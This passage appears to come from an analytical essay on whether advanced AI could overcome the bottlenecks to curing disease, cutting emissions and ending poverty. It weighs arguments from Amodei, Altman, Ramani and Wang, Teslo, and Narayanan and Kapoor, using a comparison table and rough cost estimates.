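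However, the formula also allows very large gains. If AI made 90% of tasks free, output could rise tenfold, and at 99%, a hundredfold. The gains therefore depend heavily on the definition of AGI. A system limited to remote work would leave construction, nursing and farming as weak links. One that met the survey definition of high-level machine intelligence could do every task, so only waiting times, scarce materials and human decisions would limit it. Ramani and Wang avoid the issue by defining transformative AI by its measured effect on the economy.

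### Disease, climate and poverty

The three problems differ in how much of each is a shortage of knowledge:

| Problem | What people don't know | What else stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | What causes Alzheimer's; how to cure many cancers; how to slow ageing | Long trials; getting existing treatments to patients |
| Climate change | How to make clean steel, cement and jet fuel cheaply; how to remove carbon cheaply | Replacing power stations and furnaces; permits for power lines; who pays |
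| Poverty | Which policies would work in a particular country; how to breed better crops | Corruption, war, weak governments and trade barriers |

Amodei's argument is strongest for disease, because no amount of money or goodwill would cure Alzheimer's today, and people generally use a good medicine once it exists. But tuberculosis still kills over a million people a year, decades after doctors learned to cure it with antibiotics. Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

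Climate change is in between, because knowledge can reduce the conflict over who pays by lowering the cost. People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If removing a tonne cost $500, removing all of that would cost $20 trillion a year, which no group of governments would agree to. At $50 a tonne, it would cost $2 trillion, a little under 2% of the world economy. Governments might agree to pay that, though they would still argue about how to split it.

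The hardware also takes time. Altman, an investor in the fusion company Helion, wrote in 2022 that it was on pace to produce more energy from fusion than it used by 2024, but it missed that date. His plan to build a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week would increase electricity demand each year by about 1.5% of the world's present use, which would raise emissions unless clean power supplied it.

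Poverty is the hardest case. If 800 million people were each a dollar a day short of the poverty line, the total shortfall would be $292 billion a year, or about 0.3% of the world economy. The world could afford that now, but it lacks the willingness to pay and a reliable way to get the money to people in countries with wars or corrupt officials. Economic growth would have a more lasting effect than transfers, and better advice might well produce growth, but a government that profits from current conditions has little reason to take it.

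### Could AI remove the bottlenecks too?

Optimists can reply that AI could work directly on the bottlenecks that all these arguments treat as fixed. Teslo accepts that AI already helps clinical trials a little by drafting documents and matching patients to studies. Amodei suggests that it could help people claim all the benefits they are legally entitled to, make legal decisions more consistent, and help citizens find common ground. Helping people claim benefits seems the most promising of these ideas, because it requires no agreement about goals beyond existing law. Farrell and Han (2025) warn in *AI and Democratic Publics* that proposals to improve democracy with AI often rest on strong, unstated assumptions about how democracy works.

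Robots could remove many of the physical weak links. Altman imagines people building the first million humanoid robots, which then run mines, trucks and factories to build more. If their number doubled every year, a million would become about a billion in ten years. This scenario is the strongest reply to Ramani and Wang, whose essay relied on how far robotics lagged behind language models in 2023. It is a much weaker reply to Teslo, because a billion robots could recruit patients and deliver drugs but could not make a disease progress faster.

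AI might help by persuading people who distrust a treatment or a policy. Amodei observes that most people eventually adopt a useful technology when they can choose for themselves, but that collective decisions have held back technologies such as nuclear power. This suggests that new medicines will spread more easily than climate policies, which require collective decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Even if they are wrong, a coal company could use the same AI as its opponents. Amodei acknowledges that AI could help both sides of any conflict, and sees "no strong reason" to expect it to favour democracy and peace.

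### What depends on the architecture

Most of these arguments apply equally to a transformer, one of LeCun's world models or a large team of human geniuses. Any of them would have to wait for patients to have fractures in an osteoporosis trial and get permits for a power line. Amodei says powerful AI might not resemble today's language models, and Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument to every kind of AI.

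The main exception is knowledge that nobody has written down. Ramani and Wang point out that experts often can't explain how they do their work, so an AI system would have to learn much of it on the job. Current models are weak at lasting learning, which matters a great deal here because a system that forgot its lessons would be slow to discover how a particular hospital or ministry really operates. A design that learned continually could remove that obstacle, but it would not overcome opposition from officials who already understand the plan.
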